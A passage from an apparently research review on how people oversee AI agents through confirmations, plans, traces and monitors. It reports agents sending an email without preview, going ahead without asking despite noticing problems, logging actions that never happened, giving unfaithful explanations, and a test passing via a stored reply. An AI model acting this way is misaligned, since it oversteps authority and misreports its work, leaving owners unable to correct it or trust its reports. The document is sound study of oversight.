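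Participants told Chen and colleagues that they needed both a way to intervene and a way to recognise, while the agent was working, when their judgement was needed. A stop button doesn't help much if the step that sends the address looks like the twenty steps before it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports something similar from a small preliminary study, in which people talked most readily about programming with AI. They often decided whether to check further by seeing whether the result appeared to work, and said that a failure could "snap" them back into checking. A crash alerts the user to a problem in a program, but an order form with the wrong address looks just as finished as one with the right address.

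### Approving a plan that looks right

The plan-based strategies seem to have helped in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but an earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that people spot a plan's flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people recruited online six everyday tasks to do with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action before it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither. All said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

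The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. In the table, a judgment is correct if the person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The ranges cover the four groups.

| Task | Agent's plan | Judged the plan correctly | Right result, no involvement | Right result, involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
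| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

On average, participants judged half the plans correctly, which is about what someone would score by trusting every plan without reading it.

The currency task shows how a plan can look complete but still fail. The user wanted one transaction to buy euros and another to sell dollars. The plan mentioned both but put them in a single step, and the agent dropped one because it carried out only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, but most people either didn't notice the problem or didn't know how to fix it. Even among those who could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% ended up with both transactions.

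The researchers rated the plan for the credit card task as flawed, but the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome. The low percentages for flawed plans therefore somewhat overstate how gullible participants were.

Letting people edit plans also made all three correct ones worse on average. In the alarm task, 95% and 89% of results were right in the two groups that had to accept the plan, compared with 75% and 82% in the two that could edit it. Changing a correct plan for the worse is underreliance, and the 39% of plans that Claude Code's users reject may also include good ones. Participants who could edit plans found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

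Correcting the agent during execution clearly helped in only one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The trip came out right 3% to 6% of the time when no one checked the steps, and 22% to 23% of the time when someone did. More than three-quarters of the people who saw the steps still got a wrong result, even though they could compare it with the request.

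*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level detail. Data from He and colleagues support this. Of 717 cases with a faultless plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong or left one out, as it would if it made a payment for the wrong amount.

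The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared. Current models would write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to see. Much of the misplaced trust, according to He and colleagues, came from plans that were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for, and newer models are also better at writing such plans.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if part of a plan's benefit doesn't depend on the user's scrutiny. An agent following a list of steps may stray less from the task, even if the user only skimmed the list before approving it. Chen and colleagues' result is compatible with that explanation but doesn't establish it. Scrutiny would probably help more if plans included the details that could cause harm. For example, a user who reads "Fill the cart, then enter the delivery address" can't tell that the agent will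 use their mother's old address, but they might notice if the plan named the street.

### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

Several of the researchers behind the four-strategy experiment had earlier studied websites that try to manipulate their visitors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one manipulative design. One site had already ticked a box that shared the visitor's data, for example, and another slipped an extra item into the cart. (This is a different group from the one that tested models on dangerous moments in Chinese apps.)

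The researchers first ran six agents on the sites without supervision. Agents built on Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided ten of the manipulations and fell for six. OpenAI's Operator, which worked in a web browser, did best, avoiding eleven and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. They could pause the video. Skipping the task counted as disagreeing with the agent, and letting the video run counted as approval.

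| Manipulation | Operator unsupervised | People alone avoided it | People supervising avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | Asked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | Asked | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose data | Asked | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | Asked | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that seems compulsory | Asked | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other eleven | Avoided all | 90% | 98% |

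Averaged over all 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when acting alone and 85% when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 tasks, but their figures show that avoidance rose in ten, stayed the same in four that everyone avoided either way, and fell in two. Only 10 to 12 people saw each design in each condition, so one person can change a percentage by eight to ten points.

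In eleven of the designs, the agent needed no help, and the supervisor only had to let it continue. In five, Operator had stopped to ask when it ran unsupervised. In those five, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time when working alone and 54% of the time when supervising the agent. Nearly half the manipulations still succeeded under supervision, even though participants almost always examined what the agent was doing when it asked them explicitly. Examining a page doesn't help people who think the manipulation is a normal requirement. One participant accepted the registration because some websites do require an account to post.

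The recording may have made supervision look worse than it would be with a live agent, because doing nothing approved the next step. A real prompt can hold the agent until the user answers. But the design also made supervisors look better, because every site contained a manipulation. Refusing was therefore always safe, and a participant who refused all 16 tasks would have had a perfect score. Many participants ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. The study can't show how many harmless tasks they would have stopped.

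Supervision also changed what people looked at. Several participants examined only the product the agent had picked and overlooked manipulative claims attached to the others. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and noticed only on returning to the site that they might be too small. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling.

Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. That gap is small, and there may have been less to notice when the agent avoided the manipulation. The participants' accounts are better evidence. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and its live actions, often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. A phone owner at the checkout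 sees even fewer of the alternatives than they did, because the page lists only what the agent put in the cart.

### An email nobody had approved

People can also object to an action that turns out well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. Four tasks ended in information, advice or a schedule. In the fifth, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the message first.

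The students rated each task on five-point scales. Their trust averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish to have the agent ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for the others. The stakes alone can't explain this difference, because that wish averaged only 2.40 when the agent checked which version of a graded assignment to submit, although a mistake there could cost them marks. In that task the agent only gave an answer, which the student could still check.

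All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation when they wrote about the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought something should have stopped it first. The researchers call this delegation regret.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the dissatisfaction came from overstepped authority and not from errors. The role of overstepped authority is well supported, but it is less certain that errors played no part. The email also had the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some students may have disliked the email itself. The survey asked for the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which encourages complaints. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of embarrassment in front of a professor, because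 only one task sent anything to another person.

The study of students shows that users want an agent to ask before it does something other people will see. It didn't test whether the students would have caught a mistake in the preview. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so users' desire for approval is poor evidence that approval works. Asking for approval still has value of its own, because a person may reasonably want the final say on a letter that carries their name.

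Mittal and colleagues suggest building oversight around the user's "mandate", or expectations about how the agent should do the task. The agent's display would group its actions by goal, and the user would oversee changes to the terms of the job instead of approving each action. For example, Muse's offer to take $100 less than Robb's minimum changed the terms, while telling a buyer that the item was still available did not. This approach would greatly reduce the number of prompts, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps people catch more problems.

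### Agents that choose when to ask

If the agent asks only when it has a reason to, its questions stay rare and the user may keep reading them. VeriOS, which Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, built with the phone maker OPPO, learns to recognise four kinds of situation that call for a question:

- Something has gone wrong on the device, such as a lost connection.
- The next action is sensitive, such as tapping a control that may release the user's location.
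- The instruction lacks information.
- Several choices would fit the instruction.

At each step, VeriOS classifies the current screen as one of these four situations or as normal. If the screen is normal, it acts. Otherwise it must ask the user a question and use the answer to choose its action. It can ask only once per step. The researchers trained it on labelled screens, alternating between two exercises. In one it named the situation and wrote a question, and in the other it chose the right action given the question and the answer.

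The dataset contains 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites, and about 60% of them show one of the four problems. Existing models sorted the test screens correctly 47% to 61% of the time, compared with 80% for a version of VeriOS. The best version of VeriOS took the right action on 94% of the sensitive screens and 73% of those with missing information, but only 48% of those with several choices. It took the right action on 70% of normal screens, about the same as the best existing model.

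The 80% figure counts two kinds of mistake equally, so it doesn't show what share of dangerous actions VeriOS would ask about. If VeriOS mistakes a sensitive action for missing information, it still asks the user, and no harm follows. If it mistakes the action for a normal screen, it goes ahead without asking. The test also replaced users with scripts that always gave the right answer, so it didn't measure the risk that a tired person would tap "yes" without checking.

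*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) asks real people about their preferences. The study began by giving a browser agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week. One asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. The researchers later interviewed the participants about cases like this, and in 95% of the cases the participants had not realised there was a choice.

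Morae therefore works through questions at every step, such as whether several products match the request or whether the user left out a date. If no answer suggests an ambiguity, it continues. If one does, it checks whether it has enough detail for an informed decision, and looks for more if it doesn't. Then it pauses and presents the options as buttons or fields. Before pausing, it finishes any action the decision depends on. For example, it would sort the drinks by price before asking which one to buy.

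The researchers tested this on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause.

| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses that were warranted (precision) | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Needed pauses that it made (recall) | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Success when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |

Morae caught more of the moments when it needed to ask the user a question, but did worse on tasks where it didn't need to ask. About four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early.

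Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and a simpler agent on shopping, calendar and document tasks. With Morae they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the simpler agent. They also completed more tasks with Morae, and all ten preferred it. They took longer with it, an average of 129 seconds compared with 87 with Operator. At $20 an hour, the extra time costs 24 cents, which is a lot for a minor choice such as the flavour of water. But the agent's question may be the only chance to choose for people who can't see the alternatives on the screen. In the earlier field study, tasks took about 217 seconds with a screen reader alone.

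### The question that never comes

An agent that picks its own moments won't ask about a danger it doesn't see. Two things have to go right for a question to prevent harm, since the agent has to ask it and the user has to refuse:

catch rate = (share of harmful actions the agent asks about) × (share of those the user refuses).

If an agent asked about 70% of harmful actions, roughly Morae's recall for preferences, a user who refused all of those would stop 70% of harmful actions, and a user who refused half would stop 35%. An agent that asks before every action asks about all the harmful ones, but users may then refuse only something like the 13.6% that Anthropic measured. On these figures, users would stop more harmful actions with the selective agent as long as they refused at least 20% of the ones it asked about. That seems achievable if the questions are rare, but the figures come from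 quite different tasks, and nobody has measured both how often an agent asks about harmful actions and how often its users refuse them.

The 30% of harmful actions that the agent misses are probably those that resemble normal ones, so they may look normal to the owner too.

Agents sometimes recognise a problem but don't ask the user about it. On the site with the ticked box, two of the agents in Tang and colleagues' study noted that the box was ticked and left it because their task didn't require changing it. One saw a duplicate item in the cart and went on to the checkout. These models were from early 2025, but in the tests on Chinese apps, a 2026 version of Gemini also sometimes went ahead when it should have asked.

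Peng and colleagues propose that the agent should score each step for how much it needs a pause, and that payments should trigger a pause at a lower score than scrolling does. A ten-second question costs the user 5.6 cents. If the user catches half of the mistakes they are asked about, the checking rule makes a question about a $300 payment worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 2,700. For a $3 item, the chance has to exceed 1 in 27. An agent might be able to recognize a 1 in 27 chance that it is wrong, but to decide when to ask about severe failures, it would have to estimate its own error rate accurately enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 5,000, which would be remarkably difficult.

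Software outside the agent can watch for trouble instead. *CURA* (2026) found that desktop agents' own reports of completion were a poor signal of failure, and describes a monitor that does not use them. The monitor tracks the agent's effort, its reasoning and changes on the screen, adds up the signs of risk, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit calibrated on successful runs. Paired with a frontier AI model that stepped in as overseer when an alarm was raised, the monitor helped rescue 23 of 70 failed runs, and the overseer was needed in only 38 runs total.

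Using evidence from the planning stage, the monitor could partly predict which runs would fail before the agent started. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, it ranked the failing run as riskier 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for deciding where to focus attention, but far from reliable. This kind of monitor also seems best suited to agents that visibly struggle, since an agent that confidently sends a message to the wrong person may show no sign of trouble.

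A fixed rule doesn't require the agent to know when it might be wrong. For example, the phone's software could ask the owner about every payment to a new recipient and hold the payment until they answer. The software only has to recognise the kind of action, which is much easier than recognising a mistake. But nearly all its questions will be about harmless actions, so the rule can't cover many kinds of action.

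### Which confirmations changed the outcome

The clearest evidence that asking a question changes what users end up with comes from Morae, which asked about something only the user could know and described the options before acting. In He and colleagues' experiment, checking individual steps helped participants when the error was on the screen and they could compare it with the request, though most still missed it. Tang and colleagues' supervisors did better than people working alone on four of the five designs where Operator had asked for help, and worse on the fifth, which looked like normal practice. All of these checks depend on timing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that when an agent asks after an irreversible act, "the interaction is notification rather than control". The same applies to reviewing finished work, the subject of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant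 Oversight* (2026), where the user looks for errors that have already happened.

Problems were also very common in these experiments. Half of He and colleagues' plans were flawed, half of Morae's test tasks needed a pause, and all of Tang and colleagues' websites were manipulative. Participants therefore had far more reason to stay alert than a phone owner has. Anthropic's testers, who each met only one planted command, were in a position closer to a phone owner's and did much worse.

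Confirmations can change outcomes when the user knows the right answer, the question contains the detail that might be wrong, and the agent waits for a reply. Nobody has shown that they still do after users have answered "yes" for months. An experimenter could test this by giving people a phone agent for a few months, planting a wrong address in one order after the hundredth, and counting how many people stop that order.

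## Explanations and activity records: do they help users find errors?

Many agents keep a trace, which is a record of their steps, their stated reasons and screenshots. Many also attach a short explanation to the result. Either could help an owner spot a wrong address before placing an order, or work out afterwards where a message went, but either could also reassure an owner who should have looked more closely.

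The closest evidence comes from three studies of people checking a browser agent, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

### Pizza, tuna and an aquarium

The first study used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. It shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

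One of nine completed attempts at the pizza task had a wrong result, as did five of ten at the tuna task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. The researchers judged results leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified something else. Some participants noticed a mistake but couldn't get it fixed, so these figures don't measure how many errors people overlooked.

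The aquarium task shows both problems. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

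In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have found the error by checking the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

Nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, plans or screenshots were long, repetitive or hard to follow. Several checked the trace only if the final result seemed odd, so an estimated ticket price, which doesn't seem odd, wouldn't prompt them to check. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

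### Earlier experiments with AI advice

Earlier research found that explanations can fail in this way with AI systems that only give advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people across their studies either judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or answer questions from law school admission tests. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the law questions.

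On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation, 88%. In the beer and law tasks, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether those were right or wrong. This raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so their average on the beer reviews barely changed. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's errors there were obvious to people. Better explanations, in which a researcher chose the highlighted passages instead of the AI, did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either.

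One possible remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these designs cognitive forcing.

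| | Explanation at once | Forced thinking | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI's advice was wrong, people who never saw that advice still did much better. Accuracy across all meals barely changed, so forced thinking must have led to fewer correct answers on meals where the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals.

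That trade-off looks worse when failures are rare. If the same percentages held for a phone agent that fails severely in 2 of 1,000 errands, forced thinking would stop about one more severe failure in every 3,000 errands but spoil about 150 correct errands. If each failure lost the user $300, forced thinking would be worthwhile only if each spoiled errand cost less than about $2, before counting the time spent thinking.

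This study only weakly supports the common claim that people dislike being forced to think. Participants rated the forced designs as significantly more complex, but the difference in how much they wanted to use them was small and not significant. More worryingly, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A maker who picks the design with the best user ratings could easily pick one that lets more errors through.

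Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three ways of forcing people to think failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises the research as showing that such methods reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. People who just become more suspicious refuse good recommendations more often as well as bad ones, as the cautious user does in the thousand-errand example.

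### When checking is cheaper than redoing

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

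The line made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), because following a line takes much less effort than solving a big maze. Giving the route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, since people had to trace the words through the maze. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, which fits the checking rule.

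In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. This result is of limited use for phones, because software that can mark an error has already detected it and could block the mistaken order without involving the owner.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) conclude from 29 published results that explanations help when they let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results with such explanations, a person and an AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three people did as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so their classification may exaggerate the pattern. The maze experiments are stronger support because the researchers directly varied how hard it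 was to check the answer.

Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which is slow to find but quick to check. They add that the check may be able to prove an answer right but not prove it wrong. In a maze, for example, a valid route to an exit proves that the exit is right, but an invalid route doesn't prove it wrong, because another route may lead there.

This lowers c in the checking rule. A perfect check of the $300 errand is worth up to 108 seconds of the owner's time, so it is worth doing if the agent displays the one fact that matters and the owner can confirm it in five seconds, but not if the owner has to repeat three minutes of shopping.

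### Three summaries of the same kind of record

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make traces easier to check. They built three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" summary was a short text describing the answer and how the agent reached it, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the result, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions.

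Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study, reviewed finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct. With each kind of summary, they saw two wrong answers and one right one. The full trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
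| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The specification did best and took the longest. But each summary was paired with different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. The gap of six judgments between the best and worst designs could also be partly luck.

Six of the twelve participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and copy the price for the wrong day. A flowchart shows the first two steps but doesn't show the mistake in the third, so it gives users a reason to accept the answer without the information they need to check it.

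The specification showed some of those facts, including what the agent had looked for but not found. People still wanted to know how the agent had reached its answer. They opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

### Thirteen errors out of 24

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight results each, four with this design and four with the original trace. Half the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per result and could use the browser freely.

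The counts in this table follow from the percentages and average scores in the paper.

| | Original trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct result | 5.05 | 4.71 |

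The paper reports the differences as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new design. With a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, the effect size was −0.67, or −0.65 after a correction for small samples. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, and the effect on confidence when people missed an error was 0.85.

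With 12 participants, all three figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be a very large saving or none. For accuracy, the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. A study of two separate groups would need nearly 500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. The interval for participants' confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The researchers also compared several subsets of the data, which makes it more likely that one interval would exclude zero by chance.

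The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that people no longer rejected. They caught 13 of 24 errors with each design. In the terms used for the thousand errands, underreliance fell from 8% to zero and overreliance stayed at 46%.

The change in confidence may matter more. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong result were less confident than people who accepted a correct one, by 1.4 points on the seven-point scale. That difference disappeared with the new design. An owner with a vague doubt about an order can check the shop's app before confirming, but has less reason to do so if a tidier display removes the doubt and leaves the error.

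The ticks may have caused this. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met still got a green tick. They acknowledge that the ticks might have raised confidence, but they did not test a version without them. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

Even with the faster design, participants spent an average of 221 seconds checking each result, including the correct ones. At $20 an hour, that time costs $1.23, about twice what a perfect check would save on the $300 errand, and these checks caught only about half the errors. Phone owners meet far fewer errors than these participants did, so they would have little reason to spend nearly four minutes on each check.

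### Why an agent's own account may be false

The pizza log shows how an error can enter the trace. Suppose an agent taps the plus sign beside a carton of milk and the app doesn't respond. If the agent misreads the screen, it records the milk as added. A summary written from that record then includes the milk, and the milk is ticked on a checklist based on the summary. The owner sees a record, a summary and a checklist that agree because they all repeat the same misreading.

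An agent's stated reasons can also be false because the explanation an AI model writes may not describe how it made the choice. An agent might pick a brand because it came first in a list, then say that the brand offered the best value. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies that found this problem in language models, and Reece suspected that Muse had made up its first explanation of how it had seen a user's messages.

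Fok and Weld argue that when a person has to decide whether an answer is right, the faithfulness of the explanation is largely irrelevant, because what matters is whether the person can verify the answer. This is true of a choice of brand, where a made-up reason does little harm if the cart shows which brand the agent chose. The argument applies poorly to statements about what the agent did, such as how many cartons it added or who received a message, because those statements are what the user needs to verify.

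A user can verify those statements only against something the agent didn't write, such as the shop's order page or a log of taps and sent messages kept by the phone's software. Screenshots are better evidence than descriptions, but they show only the moments when they were taken.

### Stated uncertainty and sources

An agent could also mark the parts of its work it is unsure about, which seems likely to direct users' attention well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the result depends on how the AI presents its uncertainty. It compared uncertainty marked on individual words, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole.

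Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marking relations did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's estimate of its own reliability instead of checking. Marking relations and using a single mark for the whole answer both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

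Other experiments have had better results. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, cite work by Kim and colleagues in which wording that expressed uncertainty helped reduce overreliance. In Bansal and colleagues' studies, people who saw the AI's confidence did about as well as those who also saw explanations. Showing uncertainty can help only when the AI detects it. An agent that takes a delivery address from an out-of-date contact card may have no indication that the address is wrong.

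Similarly, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). In the second trace study, four participants defended wrong answers by pointing to the evidence they were shown.

The effect of an explanation seems to depend on the evidence it contains. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI's help. Some saw explanations that extracted the relevant passages and described how each one contributed to the AI's verdict or its certainty. They did not accept more wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Earlier fact-checking studies found that more abstract summaries could mislead people. The researchers suggest that specific evidence makes contradictions easier to notice, but they warn that an AI could also persuade people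 with passages taken out of context.

### Two checkout messages

Suppose someone asks a phone agent to order taco ingredients for their mother, who moved last month. The agent uses her old address, adds six cartons of milk instead of three, and can't find sour cream. It could ask for confirmation in two ways.

The first message is "I found your taco ingredients, compared prices and checked the delivery details. Everything is ready to order." The second is "Deliver to 9 Oak Road. 6 cartons of milk (you asked for 3). Sour cream not found. 11 other products, $46.20 in total."

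| Problem | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Old address | Implies that the address is right | Reveals it to an owner who reads the street and remembers the move |
| Six cartons of milk | Hides it | States both numbers |
| No sour cream | Hides it | States it |
| Wrong kind of tortilla | Hides it | Hides it, unless the owner opens the list |

The first message describes a sensible process, much like the flowchart, but the owner can't check any of it without opening the shop's app. Checking the order there might take 30 seconds, which costs 17 cents. In the $300 example, that is worthwhile only if it catches at least 28% of severe failures. Reading the second message takes perhaps five seconds, which is worthwhile if it catches at least 4.6% of them. The second message also starts with the address, which is the detail most likely to contain a severe mistake.

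For the second message to be useful, the phone's software should copy the address and quantities from the shop's checkout page. If the agent writes them from its own record, the message may list the three cartons it meant to order instead of the six in the cart. The software should also take the "3" from the owner's original request, because an agent that misheard the request would repeat the misunderstanding.

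Software that can compare three with six could also correct the order or stop it, just as the maze software could have blocked a route through a wall. The owner could then concentrate on the address, which software can't identify as wrong if it has no record of the move. Nobody has tested these two messages on phone owners. The evidence favours the second, but an owner who has read fifty accurate messages may stop reading the street name.

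### Reading the record afterwards

Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed people about OpenClaw, an open-source computer agent. Many sensed that it was risky but couldn't say what it could access or what would remain after they removed it. They wanted a way to reconstruct what it had done, not just more warnings beforehand.

Peng and Li therefore designed AgentTrace, a display with five views of a finished task: the steps in order, the files and services the agent touched, the permissions it used, what prompted each action, and the changes that remained afterwards. Twelve people inspected three scripted tasks, using either AgentTrace or an ordinary chat-style summary with a simplified log. In one task, the agent succeeded but left a background process running and a network port open.

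| | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified (of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning the clean-up (of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |

These improvements are large, and all were statistically significant despite the small sample. But AgentTrace was a mock-up whose records were complete and true by design. The records also listed lasting changes, which naturally helped people answer questions about them. The experiment shows that people can use a good record, but not whether software can produce one for a real agent. Participants also rated their trust as better calibrated, at 5.2 out of 7 compared with 3.3, but a self-rating can't establish that it was. The third trace study suggests that people can feel surer without catching more errors.

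Even in a complete record, the important decision may be hard to find. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could find consequential decisions by coding agents. They took 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions, and cut off each record before the objection. The models then had to identify that decision and point to the evidence for it.

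The two best models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of sessions when they read the original record. That rose to 61% when software first grouped each request with the actions and replies that followed it, and kept links to the original text. Across three of the models, the rate of finding correct evidence in original records fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Every session contained a decision that a user had objected to, so these rates don't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm.

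In another part of the test, the researchers made 500 changes to the documented behaviour of software, choosing changes that left every existing test passing. A successful outcome is therefore weak evidence that the work was done correctly. Yet some of the 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. A phone owner might likewise treat an order number as a guarantee that the agent placed the right order, although it proves only that the shop accepted an order.

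Sun and colleagues also added their review method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In each case, Codex disclosed an important issue only with the review. In one, a connection test had passed by reusing a stored reply, so Codex had never contacted the live service. Five illustrative cases can't establish a success rate, and the researchers did not measure whether human reviewers made better decisions. Still, if a phone agent had to report "I used the address from an old contact card," its owner would have something specific to check.

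The later an owner reads an activity record, the less of the loss they can usually recover. If R is the part of the loss L that is still recoverable, reading the record saves d × p × R on average, while a check beforehand saves d × p × L. An owner who finds a wrong grocery address within minutes may be able to cancel the order, so R is close to the full price. After delivery, R may be half the price. For a disclosed home address, R is close to zero, however clear the record is.

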